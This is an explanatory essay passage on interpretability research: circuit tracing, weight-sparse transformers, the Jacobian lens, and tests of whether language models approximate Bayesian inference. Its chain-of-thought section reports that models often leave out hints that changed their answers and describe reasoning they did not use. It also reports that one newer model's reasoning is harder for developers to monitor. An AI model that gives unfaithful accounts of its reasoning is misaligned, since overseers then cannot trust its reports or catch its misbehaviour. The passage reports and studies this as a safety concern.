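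Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a free version of its software, that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output. According to a summary by Knowledge Atlas, the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts. Gao and colleagues write that a circuit traced this way may also partly reflect the components researchers chose to insert. Researchers can guard against this by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. But they have to do this for each graph, and a graph covers only one prompt.

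### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the original network readable enough that it wouldn't need a replacement. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations.

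In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. To find the parts responsible, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, fixing each removed part at its average activity. They were left with 12 nodes and 9 connections, which work in two steps:

1. One unit detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
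2. At the end of the text, a later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

This is close to a rule in MYCIN's sense, although nobody wrote it. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged the network's performance on the task, so the network did rely on these circuits.

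A second circuit helps the model decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a longer list dilutes the signal. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols average 0.2, but among 40 symbols they average 0.05. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way. The circuit let people know in advance where the model would go wrong, which is what Khripin wanted from an interpretable system.

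The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but closing the quotation uses only nine. The models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

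Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually. They removed one weight at a time and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short tests that might identify these places, such as "the word is a verb of speaking".

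To score a test, the researchers put the weight back only where the test held. Doing so had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance, and putting the weight back everywhere else could restore no more than 25%. They rejected any test that held in more than half of all places, then checked the best test on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
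| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had a reliable description, but almost no weights in the ordinary models did. This is strong evidence that reading an ordinary model's weights one by one won't work.

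Even a successful description states only when a weight matters. The weight of −1 in our small network could be described perfectly this way, because it matters exactly when A and B are both present. A reader with this description would still not know that the weight lowers the probability of disease, or that it does so by switching off unit 2.

### Words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues found a way to get names from the language model itself. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text. They average this over 1,000 prompts so that a word's pattern does not depend on any single prompt. For a new prompt, the lens lists words that the model is in a position to say, even if it never says them.

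For example, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

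This tests a feature's name better than looking at the texts that activate it. The clinic needed biopsies to find out whether its latent variable was correctly named "disease". Here the researchers changed the pattern labelled "spider" and checked whether the rest of the network responded as it would to an ant. The network can also use one pattern in several calculations. When the researchers swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Overall, swaps of this kind succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and they worked worst for numbers.

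The patterns for words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but this figure doesn't measure how much they affect the model's behaviour. In a test with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the pattern for each intermediate concept into a part made of the patterns for words and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the patterns for words, swapping it changed the answer as expected in only 6% of cases.

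Much of the model's behavior doesn't depend on the words the lens lists. Asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named García Márquez. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed the answer to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" during both tasks, so a word's presence in the list doesn't prove that the model is using it.

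The lists also contain only single words or pieces of words, and some make no sense to the researchers. They don't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could form the rule that spiders have eight legs, but the list would be the same if the model were counting eight spiders. Anthropic did this research on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

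### Whether a model's own account is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. It has the sentences and connections that the lists of words lack, and anyone can read it. MYCIN's trace was faithful because the program printed the rules it ran, whereas a chain of thought is another output of the unlabelled weights.

The written steps do contribute to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave it school mathematics problems. Its performance suffered much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its inner layers.

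But a chain of thought can omit what decided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

A model's explanation can also describe a method the model did not use. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the circuit they had traced worked differently. Lipton had warned that a system trained to reproduce people's explanations may produce plausible ones that do not describe how it makes decisions.

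An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests how a model's account can be wrong without affecting the behaviour it describes. They gave a model text with lines of roughly equal length. The model could continue the text with line breaks in the right places and state how long the lines were. The researchers then replaced its internal patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The stated length of one passage changed from 46 to 65, but the model kept breaking lines in the same place. They found the same result across 11 passages. The model's statement about line length and its line breaks depended on different internal activity.

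This matters for safety because developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word, also alarmed safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reasoned in steps that people could not read at all.

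Researchers can test individual statements in a chain of thought. If a model writes that the animal is a spider, they can replace its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and see whether the number of legs in its answer changes. If it does, "spider" was a real step in the reasoning. But the test wouldn't reveal a hint that the text never mentioned, because nobody would know to look for it.

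### If the network approximates Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule combines a prior with likelihood ratios, so a network whose predictions follow the rule might seem to have readable reasons. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested how closely language models follow it. In one task, a model read a random sequence of the digits 0 to 3 and predicted the next digit.

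If the first digit is a 2, a program that used only observed frequencies would give another 2 a probability of 100%. The Bayesian method in the study starts as if it had already seen each digit half a time, so it gives 2 a probability of 50% and each of the others 16.7%. After one digit, the language models' predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies. After 256 digits, the two methods give almost the same answer, and the models came close to both.

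However, the models were not exact Bayesian reasoners, because the order of the digits changed their predictions when it should have made no difference in this task. The cause seems to be the way these networks encode the position of each word. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count for each example in a similar task, the effect of order shrank by a factor of about 21. Small networks they trained without position information showed no effect of order.

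They also used the models' internal activity to recover, almost perfectly, how many times a symbol had appeared. They then copied part of the activity from a run with one count into a run with another. In a task with two symbols, this moved the prediction 85 to 88% of the way towards the prediction for the copied count, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The model was therefore using the count, which is a reason people can understand.

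The researchers knew to look for a count because they had designed the task. When a network diagnoses a patient from a page of medical notes, nobody knows in advance which quantities it uses. Even if its output matched the correct posterior for every patient, that wouldn't show whether it relied on the symptoms, the hospital's name or the doctor's choice of words. Two networks can give the same probability for different reasons, and Bayes' rule only constrains how the probability should change once we have decided what counts as evidence.

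One could try to build a ledger from the outside by giving the model one finding at a time and recording the change in the log-odds. For overlapping findings such as A and D, the entries would depend on the order of the findings even if the model reasoned perfectly. With a real model, the final total could also depend on the order. Chlon and colleagues measured a similar effect on 1,200 exam questions by rearranging the eight worked examples before each question. The probability of the right answer typically varied by about 1.6 percentage points. Even a change this small could move a patient across a treatment threshold.

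Participants in the debate about Wentworth's argument had imagined a more useful discovery, a Bayesian network inside the neural network, with variables and arrows that researchers could locate. Chlon and colleagues did not find one, and they explicitly do not claim that the models contain literal posterior distributions. Even if someone found such a network, its variables would be latent variables learned in training, and each would need the kind of test that showed that the spider pattern stood for a spider.
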